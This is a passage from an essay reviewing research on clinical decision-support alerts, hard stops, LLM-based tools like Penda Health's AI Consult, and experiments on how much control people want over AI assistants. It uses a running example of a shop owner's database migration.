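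Clinicians override a large share of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings they consider unimportant.

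A high override rate may mean that the warnings are poor, not that the clinicians are careless. A warning about two interacting drugs may be of little use if the patient has taken them together for years or the doctor has already arranged blood tests to watch for the problem. Even when a check is fairly accurate, most of its alarms can be false if the problem it looks for is uncommon.

Some of the warnings that clinicians override are sound. Suppose software displays 1,000 warnings, clinicians override 800, and 60% of the overrides are appropriate. Clinicians should have heeded the other 320. Even if the 200 warnings they followed were all correct, they overrode more good warnings than they followed. Making every warning harder to dismiss would prevent some of the 320 mistaken overrides, but it would also hinder the 480 appropriate ones.

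### Offering a different drug or dose

A warning that only flags a drug as risky for older patients leaves the doctor to find another one. In *Computerized Decision Support to Reduce Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing to Older Emergency Department Patients*, Terrell, Perkins and colleagues (2009) tested warnings that also suggested safer drugs. They randomly assigned 63 emergency doctors to work with or without these warnings. Doctors with the warnings prescribed at least one inappropriate drug in 2.6% of visits by older patients, compared with 3.9% for the other group.

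The doctors accepted 43% of the 114 recommendations they saw. Their most common reason for refusing was that the patient had taken the drug before without problems. A prescribing program may not have this kind of information, which the doctor can supply in a short comment.

The software can also make the substitute the default. Chertow, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Guided Medication Dosing for Inpatients With Renal Insufficiency*, studied patients whose kidneys cleared drugs slowly and who therefore often needed smaller or less frequent doses. When a doctor ordered a drug, the ordering screen showed a dose and frequency already adjusted for the patient's kidney function, with a note about the adjustment, and the doctor could choose something else. The hospital switched this feature on and off in alternating two-month periods. With it on, 67% of prescriptions had an appropriate dose and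 59% had an appropriate frequency, compared with 54% and 35% with it off.

Changing the default avoids an interruption and saves the doctor a calculation, which probably explains much of its appeal. But a doctor in a hurry can accept the default without thinking. If the kidney test is out of date, the suggested dose may be wrong, and nothing on the screen will prompt the doctor to check it. An AI assistant that returns a corrected plan ready to run creates a similar risk. The note matters because it shows the user that a change was made and gives them a reason to disagree with it.

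### Blocking the order

Patients taking warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's trial of a stronger intervention, published in 2010.

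If a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. The message said that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second route only seven times. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop.

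They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them trainee doctors, at two hospitals to either the hard stop or the existing system of phone calls. The trial began in August 2006. The clinicians placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs, and 194 of these triggered the hard stop. In the comparison group, 148 orders would have triggered it.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the matching orders in the comparison group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

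The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the hard-stop group:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient didn't receive the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The university's ethics board was at first so confident in the hard stop that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. After six months, the board ended the trial early because of the risk to patients in the hard-stop group. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four patients was harmed.

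The hard stop affected only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in thirteen, went without a drug they needed. The trial can't show whether the hard stop prevented enough bleeding to justify this. Strom and Schinnar point out that measuring how much bleeding the combination caused would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

The trial counted an alert as a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the drug was an unnecessary antibiotic or warfarin that the patient urgently needed. The 57% success rate may therefore include some of the delays that ended the trial.

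The wording of the message may have contributed. It included an instruction to call the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. For a patient already taking the antibiotic, the only instruction was to stop it, after which the warfarin order would go through. It had no instructions for a patient who needed both drugs. Clinicians could still have phoned the pharmacy, but a tired trainee reading "completely prohibited" might not have realised that.

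### A language model that reviews each visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and usually works without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' decisions as they enter them in the patient's record.

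When the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes so far to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means it found nothing to worry about, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician sees a bell that they can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

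Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged. The tool can therefore interrupt people but can't block them.

A yellow flag can be enough to make a clinician check further. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought the boy had a cold until a yellow box suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

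Like the designers of ONCOCIN, Penda had to decide which differences were worth mentioning, but it did so mainly by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples. In early tests, the model gave red alerts for details missing from patients' medical histories. These requests were fairly reasonable, but meeting all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda made the standard more lenient.

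The timing was just as hard to get right. Penda's first idea was to check the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda solved this by checking each section as the clinician finished it, which worked only if the clinician wrote the notes during the visit. Some clinicians had been writing them afterwards, so Penda had to coach them to change.

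### Fewer errors on paper

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between the end of January and mid-April 2025. The tool also ran for the other clinicians with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The main results come from the last seven weeks:

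| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that the reductions may be inflated because the error rates were unusually high and the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

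The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the record-keeping. But these clinicians also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which longer notes alone can't easily explain. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

The alerts did little at first. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which is within the margin of error. Initially, between 35 and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues explain its value, and coached clinicians who ignored it. It also showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20% among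 clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

The main results show the combined effect of the tool and a management campaign. Clinicians who know that the clinic is tracking unresolved alerts may also feel less free to reject a bad one. One clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for prescribing an injection even after the notes said that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

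Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians using AI Consult, but hardly changed in the other group. AI Consult gives a reason each time, whereas a hard stop can reduce bad orders without teaching anyone why they are bad. However, the coaching could have taught clinicians the same lessons.

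The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest when the tool responded many times. Among patients who answered a call eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients didn't answer.

Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. They were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere if they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Perhaps they were happier going home with the medicine they wanted.

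### Better plans without clearly healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. In the trial, 103 clinical officers worked with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the tool's advice.

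Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a clear benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

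The clinicians' decisions did look better. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. This time the median visit length was the same in both groups, at 11 minutes.

Better plans can fail to produce a measurable health benefit if most patients recover anyway. Only about 2% of treatments failed, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so there was limited room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report that showing a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients. They estimate that the tool's true effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

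There was no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer one would probably give better advice, though clinicians would still have to act on it.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts completely and 57.3% partly, and rejected 23.2%. Clinicians usually reject prescribing warnings much more often, but partly following broad advice is easier than accepting or refusing a single warning.

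The experts thought the clinician's response to the alert was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed it at least partly. Since most of the advice was sound, many of them had probably left out something important, and a count of overrides would not include these omissions. For example, a clinician might order the recommended blood test but keep the unnecessary antibiotic.

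Clinicians may also lose interest over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot study of such a tool in a hospital emergency department. The tool was introduced safely, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. The hard stop also lost some of its effect over time, although clinicians couldn't simply stop using it.

### Following bad advice and missing good advice

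An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. The doctors judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. In 67 of those cases (58%), that advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes.

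Clinicians made much less use of the good advice. The tool helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original plan in 118 cases, which the researchers put at 22% of the times it gave such advice. In 362 cases, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite the tool's useful guidance.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians were far more willing to follow bad advice than good. When the researchers looked again at the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgment and most involved omissions. For example, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen, so the clinician could "follow" the harmful advice by changing nothing. Following good advice usually meant changing the plan, and clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations.

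Some of the gap may therefore come from clinicians sticking with their original plans. That is less worrying than clinicians abandoning sound plans on a machine's advice, but it is still a risk. An assistant that approves a flawed plan can make the person who made it more confident and less likely to ask anyone else. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the tool's bad advice.

The newer version's green ticks create a similar risk. In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red and 33.6% of those where it was green. The colours were informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong. Penda had added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. For the shop owner, a message such as "no problems found in the order of the steps" would be safer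 than a tick beside the entire migration plan, because the owner would know what the assistant had checked.

Clinicians sometimes abandon a correct judgment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate breast scans while showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but accuracy among the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

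### Deciding before seeing the advice

Critiquing might reduce this problem because people have to form their own opinion first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others recorded a provisional answer before seeing them.

Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Whether answering first helps depends on how often the person and the AI are right. If the AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements, greater resistance to its advice will usually do more harm than good.

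Experience at Penda suggests how to get some of the benefit with less resistance. Clinicians there found it hard to change a plan once they had explained it to the patient. Writing down a diagnosis is a smaller commitment, because nobody else has acted on it yet. An assistant could therefore ask for the user's plan first but comment before the user tells anyone else. The shop owner, for instance, would find it easier to accept a new order of steps before telling customers when the shop will close.

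Writing the plan first doesn't guarantee a safe final note. In the 2024 study, clinicians had usually recorded their findings and plans before pressing the button, and harmful advice still reached the final notes. But asking for a plan first gives the assistant something specific to check, unlike a request for advice alone.

### When to comment, substitute or block

These studies show how comments, substitutes and blocks each tend to fail, but we can't rank the three by their results because the studies tested them on different decisions and patients. Only the hard-stop trial directly compared a strong intervention with a weaker one for the same mistake, and it measured whether clinicians changed their orders, not whether patients bled less.

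A comment fails when people don't act on it. Penda reduced this problem by checking decisions at the right moment, interrupting only for serious concerns and explaining each one. It also needed weeks of coaching, which an assistant talking to a single shop owner can't rely on, but the assistant can control how many comments it makes. If it raises six minor points about the migration along with the early deletion, the owner may fix three of the minor ones and think they have followed the advice, without fixing the deletion.

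Suggesting a substitute makes the advice easier to follow. Both prescribing studies found improvements, and both left the doctor free to refuse. Substitutes work best when the software accounts for the properties that matter. A smaller dose for a patient with weak kidneys keeps the doctor's goal and changes one number. A different drug may have side effects that the software doesn't account for, so the doctor should be able to reject it without a long explanation.

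Blocking changes behaviour more forcefully, but it does the most harm when the software is wrong. Under the expected-cost rule, the harm of a needless hard stop on warfarin includes the chance of a blood clot during several days without the drug. Clinicians can ignore a comment they disagree with and treat the patient immediately, but they have to find a way round a hard stop while the patient waits.

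The four delays also suggest how to make a block safer. If an assistant refuses to delete the shop's old table until the copy has passed its check, it should tell the owner exactly how to go ahead anyway. This override should cover every good reason for going ahead, such as a tested backup elsewhere or a legal duty to erase the data that night. If the owner does nothing, the assistant should ask again later whether the deletion is still needed. The Pennsylvania researchers looked for missed treatment only once a month. A pharmacist with a daily list of blocked orders that nobody had replaced might have noticed the three-day delays after one day.

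## How much control people want to keep, and what it costs

Clinicians override many alerts because the alerts are wrong, so override rates can't measure how much clinicians value making the decision themselves. A better test lets people choose between keeping a decision and earning more by handing it over. In such experiments, people have often kept the decision, although they usually gave up little money by doing so and didn't always know they were giving it up.

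### What people paid in older experiments

Economists and psychologists studied how much people value control before language models were widely used. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and to estimate each person's chance of getting it right. Based on these estimates, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

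In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let participants make a risky decision themselves or delegate it to someone else. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between deciding and delegating, which gave one gamble for each option. Later, they asked the same people to value the two gambles without any decision to make. If only the money had mattered, participants would have valued both equally. On average, they valued the gamble from delegating about a sixth more than the one from deciding, so they had been accepting a worse gamble to keep the decision.

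People may need only a little control to accept help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. In a second experiment, tightening the limit on adjustments made little difference. By analogy, a shop owner might accept a corrected migration plan more readily if they could change even one detail of it.

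### An advisor or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested something closer to an AI assistant. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help:

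- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted, much like a critiquing system.
- A delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't change or veto the move.

The same language model provided all three kinds of help, and players decided each turn whether to use that help. In simulations, groups made up only of these AI agents achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain from trade, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier experiment.

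After the games, the researchers asked the players which kind of help they would choose if they played again:

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it | Change in the group's gain, compared with people playing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 107 | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 37 | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 47 | +8.4 points |
| None | 52 | – |

About four in five players therefore chose an option that let them make the final decision, even though groups did best with the delegate. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, because it was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10).

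Refusing the delegate also cost players little. Access to it raised a player's own score by an estimated 16%, which would be worth roughly 65 cents on the average bonus of $4.50, and even this increase could be due to chance. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI was good at the game, so many players probably didn't know they were giving anything up. Owens and colleagues' participants gave up money by their own estimates, so their experiment is better evidence that people knowingly pay for control.

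Zhu, Thain and colleagues think people lost the benefit of the AI's advice by filtering it. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, more often lowering than raising them. Only 30.5% of players who consulted the coach about an offer then changed it. When players consulted the coach about whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first choice 96% of the time.

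The results only partly support this explanation. Accepted trades that began with the advisor's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The larger difference was in trades that people proposed without any AI, which produced 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games. Perhaps the delegate's offers led everyone to trade better, or perhaps, as the researchers acknowledge, better negotiators chose to play by hand when the only help available was a delegate. The advisor also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, so players had less time to consider its recommendation.

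One player liked the advisor because "I still have full control," while another preferred the delegate because they wanted someone else to decide. Those who wanted no AI had been the least confident about playing well, so overconfidence doesn't easily explain their choice. Many of them didn't trust the AI.

### When a partner ignores its settings

People may also want to control how an assistant behaves when they can't control each action. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people cook soup with an AI partner in a simplified version of the game Overcooked. In some rounds, the player first chose whether to encourage or discourage two of the partner's jobs, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In others, the player saw settings they couldn't change, or no settings. The same software controlled the partner every time.

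Players rated the partner they could adjust as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two, even after the researchers accounted for the score. They were also most likely to choose it for the final round. Being able to choose the settings, rather than only see them, improved both ratings by about as much as delivering one more dish. It didn't make the partner seem more predictable, because seeing the settings was enough for that. An assistant that only shows the owner its corrected plan may therefore be easier to predict, but miss the added benefits of letting the owner change it.

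Players rated the partner lower when they thought it had ignored its settings, and ratings fell about 30% more steeply when the players had chosen those settings themselves. If the shop owner tells an assistant to leave the export step alone and it switches to a faster tool anyway, the owner may mind more than if the assistant had picked the tool in the first place. However, McDonald and Gonzalez relied on the players' impressions and didn't deliberately make the partner disobey, so a player who disliked the partner for other reasons may also have accused it of ignoring its settings.

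On three of the five kitchen layouts, players tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. The researchers take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner, but the players may not have known which settings scored best.

### Guidance that worked and automation that didn't

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for office software. One tried to carry out the user's whole request. The other gave illustrated instructions, offered to automate the trivial steps, and let the user correct its understanding of the request before it acted. Twenty people used both assistants in Google Sheets and in Figma, a design program none of them had used before. Eighteen felt more in control with the second assistant in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma.

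But the automated assistant was also much worse at the work:

| | Guided assistant | Automated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed in Sheets | 88.5% | 35.0% |
| Share of the task completed in Figma | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 89 | 192 |

Nobody finished an entire task with the automated assistant. When asked to colour the values above 40 in one column, it could colour the whole spreadsheet. The researchers designed it to attempt full automation every time, and they accepted some failures as typical of commercial products. About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with it involved undoing its mistakes.

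One participant complained that the automated assistant "had a mind of its own." It's hard to tell whether people felt this way because the assistant took over or because it kept making mistakes. Six of the 20 participants still preferred it, most of them men who worked in computer science. One explained, "I just want to get the work done." More people might agree if they used a current assistant that usually succeeds.

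### When people would rather not be asked

Asking for help takes effort too. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles. A third had no help and a third could press a button for it. The others set a timer before each puzzle and got help whenever they had done nothing for that long. In both groups with help, the software took over and moved the blocks. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the software made.

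The button and timer groups described similar amounts of control, even though the timer group didn't request help each time. The timer group rated the help as more useful, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.1, but that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people received help or how far they got with the puzzles. Some people with the button wished the software would step in when they were stuck.

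This is evidence that people don't always want to start interventions themselves, but it doesn't show that they are happy to lose control. Before the puzzle began, the timer group had chosen the delay and the number of moves, in effect agreeing on how much the software could do on its own. They could also stop it at any time. The comparison of control comes from written comments, because the researchers didn't report a separate rating for it.

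People differ in how much initiative they want an assistant to take. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), 16 people explored public data with an assistant that watched their screen and listened to them think aloud. Each then chose the setting they would want on their own computer. Seven would let the assistant help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent until they spoke to it, and three said it would depend.

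One person who chose direct help thought repeated requests for permission would become "tedious and annoying." Two of the undecided participants wanted direct help with unfamiliar material, but wanted the assistant to ask first once they knew the subject better. Someone who chose silence still wanted a warning if they were "completely misinterpreting the data." This suggests that even people who want to be left alone may welcome a comment about a serious mistake.

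Direct help in that study meant an unrequested message that the user could ignore. Allowing such messages gives up far less control than letting a delegate trade one's chips. There is much less evidence that people readily hand over the decision itself. In the negotiation, only 47 of the 243 players said they would choose the delegate again. But when the delegate was the only help available, players let it make nearly half of their offers, which means many people will delegate some decisions even if they would rather have an advisor.

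### The burden of approvals

An assistant can keep users in control by asking for their approval, but they soon get tired of approving things that don't matter. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and writes code for its user. It shows the user a plan they can edit before it starts, then asks for approval during the work before taking actions that may be irreversible. The developers marked each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model judges the "possibly" cases.

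Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it didn't need their approval to add something to a shopping cart, though four specifically wanted to approve payments. Three found having to approve a change to the plan right after requesting it excessive.

The participants complained mostly about questions with obvious answers, not about interruptions in general. Two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary, and five wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was vague. Four wanted to be able to suggest a change to an action as well as approve or refuse it.

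If the shop owner has just asked the assistant to move the deletion to the end, asking them to approve the new order wastes their time. Asking just before the deletion runs is more useful, because the assistant can then report whether the copy passed its check, and this is the owner's last chance to save the old table.

A few well-chosen questions may be enough. Mozannar and colleagues also tested the prototype with a language model simulating a user who had extra information about each task. The success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the questions don't account for all the improvement. Real users may give worse answers, especially if they are busy with something else.

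### Editing a plan together

Letting people edit the plan directly gives them more control than an approval button, but it can mean more work. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people plan kitchen chores for a two-armed robot. Each person used three versions of the software. One showed no plan, another listed the main steps, and the third let people inspect and edit every movement. In all three, people could describe the task in words and watch a simulation before running the plan on the real robot.

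People felt more autonomous with detailed editing than with no visible plan, rating their autonomy 3.50 and 3.15 on average. Ratings for the list of steps alone didn't differ significantly from either. Some participants found it easier to type a bowl's position than to describe it. Detailed editing didn't significantly improve how well the robot did the chores, so the main gain was the feeling of control.

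Editing also raised people's workload ratings to 37.9 out of 100, compared with 29.9 when they could only view the list. When Schroder and colleagues analyzed each chore separately, the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest chore. One participant called the detailed controls unnecessary there because the positions were already correct. It might therefore make sense to hide the details until the user wants to change them. For the shop's migration, a list of five steps that the owner can drag into a different order would probably be enough.

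*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied people repairing more complicated plans, which the software drew as boxes connected by arrows. The 13 participants, all from one industry research lab, could edit a box by hand or ask the model to redo a selected part, redo the whole plan, or merge or split boxes.

Most people combined these methods. They saw editing by hand as precise but laborious, and a complete rewrite as easy but risky, like "rolling a dice." Many compromised by asking the model to merge or split boxes. Yet people made slightly better plans with a simpler version of the software that offered only hand editing and complete rewrites, so extra ways to control a plan don't always improve it.

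As the participants tired during sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, they also checked the model's work less carefully and began to accept results that merely looked plausible. An assistant that asks for approval of every step in a long plan may therefore get the user's least careful answers near the end, when a safe migration reaches the deletion step.

### Deciding, feeling in control and being able to undo

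These studies call different things "control". One is wanting to make the final choice, and the best evidence of this is what people give up to keep it. Another is feeling in control, which researchers usually measure with ratings. A third is being able to reverse a change, which depends on the system and the action, whatever the person feels. Grigorev, for example, approved the command that deleted the course platform but could not undo it himself.

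| Situation | Who chose the action | Could the person stop or undo it? | Main evidence about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating through a delegate | The AI | No | Preferred kind of help |
| Cooking with an adjustable partner | The AI, influenced by the player's settings | Not during a round | Ratings and choice of partner |
| Puzzle help on a timer | The AI, within limits the player had set | Yes | Written comments |
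| Fully automated office software | The AI | Yes, with effort | Ratings of control |
| Detailed editing of robot plans | The user | Yes, until the real robot ran the plan | Ratings of autonomy |

People were most clearly reluctant to delegate in the negotiation, where they could neither veto a move nor take back a trade. Their apparent desire to decide may therefore partly be a desire to be able to reverse decisions. In the timer experiment, people could stop the software and didn't seem to miss starting it themselves. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

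Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a delegate that announces its move, waits a short time, and then goes ahead unless the user vetoes it. If people liked this delegate as much as the advisor, being able to stop a move would seem to matter more to them than making it themselves. But users who felt they had to check every move would lose the time that delegating was supposed to save.

The three kinds of control can also conflict. If an assistant asks the owner to approve 20 harmless steps, the owner decides everything but may be approving without reading by the twentieth request. If it makes those changes itself and provides an undo button, the owner decides less but may have more attention left for the one step that can't be undone. As in the studies of drivers and people using robot arms, counting how often the machine acts wouldn't show which approach the owner prefers.

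### Separating size from quality

Few of these studies vary the size of a correction while keeping its quality the same. The negotiation experiment used one model throughout but varied who had the final word rather than how much the AI changed. In the office software study, the assistant that did more also performed worse. We therefore can't tell whether people prefer small edits for their own sake or because they expect large ones to go wrong.

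He and colleagues ran a separate test, without users, in which a model repaired broken plans by rewriting either the whole plan or only a selected part. Rewriting a part left all the other steps untouched, while rewriting everything changed at most about 3% of them on average. But on a set of maths problems, the fully rewritten plans led to the right answer 84% of the time and the partly rewritten ones 55%. The model had seen only the selected part when rewriting it, and letting it see the whole plan raised the 55% to 66%. An experiment that offered users these two kinds of repair would therefore be comparing a more reliable assistant with a less reliable one, as well as a larger edit with a smaller one.

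A better experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers write working plans of eight steps, including database migrations, and put one fault in each.
2. They prepare two corrections for every plan. The small one changes one step and the large one changes five, but both are equally long, take the same time to run and lead to the same result.
3. They run both corrections repeatedly on a test system and discard any pair whose success rates differ. Experts who don't know the purpose of the study check that the two are equally clear and safe.
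4. Participants get time to learn the original plan and choose some of its details, so that it feels like their own. They also see how often the correction succeeded in testing.
5. The computer randomly decides whether each participant gets the small or the large correction, whether the assistant asks first or acts and then reports, and whether there is an undo button.

Participants would earn a bonus if the plan worked. Afterwards, they would name the smallest payment for which they would let the assistant correct their next plan in the same way. The computer would then draw a random amount. If that amount was at least what they asked for, they would receive it and the assistant would correct the plan. Otherwise, they would repair the plan themselves. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much could lose them a payment they would have accepted.

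Suppose that when the assistant asks first and there is no undo button, people want to be paid 20 cents to accept a small correction and 50 cents to accept a large one. The extra 30 cents can't be due to quality, because both kinds of correction work equally well and participants know it. If adding an undo button cut the gap to 5 cents, most of the dislike of large corrections would come from the fear of being stuck with them. If the gap were much wider than 30 cents when the assistant acted without asking, people would mind large corrections mainly when they hadn't agreed to them.

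Part of the price might just cover the time it takes to read five new steps. The researchers could measure this by paying a random half of the participants for their reading time and checking whether that half asks for less. They should also test everyone on what the corrected plan does, since people might be content with a large correction they don't understand.

The experiment would need more participants than the recent studies of AI assistants described here, which had between 12 and 243. It would need about 390 people for each size of correction to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% of people accepting a correction at a given price. It should also include a few corrections that don't work, with test results showing that they don't, to find out whether people who happily accept large changes still check them.

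## Who has the authority to change the plan

An assistant deciding what to do about step D can't run an experiment like that on the shop owner, so it relies on training and rules that its developer settled in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such rules. The two sets mostly agree about what an assistant may do to somebody else's plan, but differ more in how much they leave to the assistant's judgement.

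### What two developers tell their assistants

Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want big changes to its content. Someone who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. Claude should also pay attention to the user's wellbeing. For example, if a programmer says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress, without being paternalistic.

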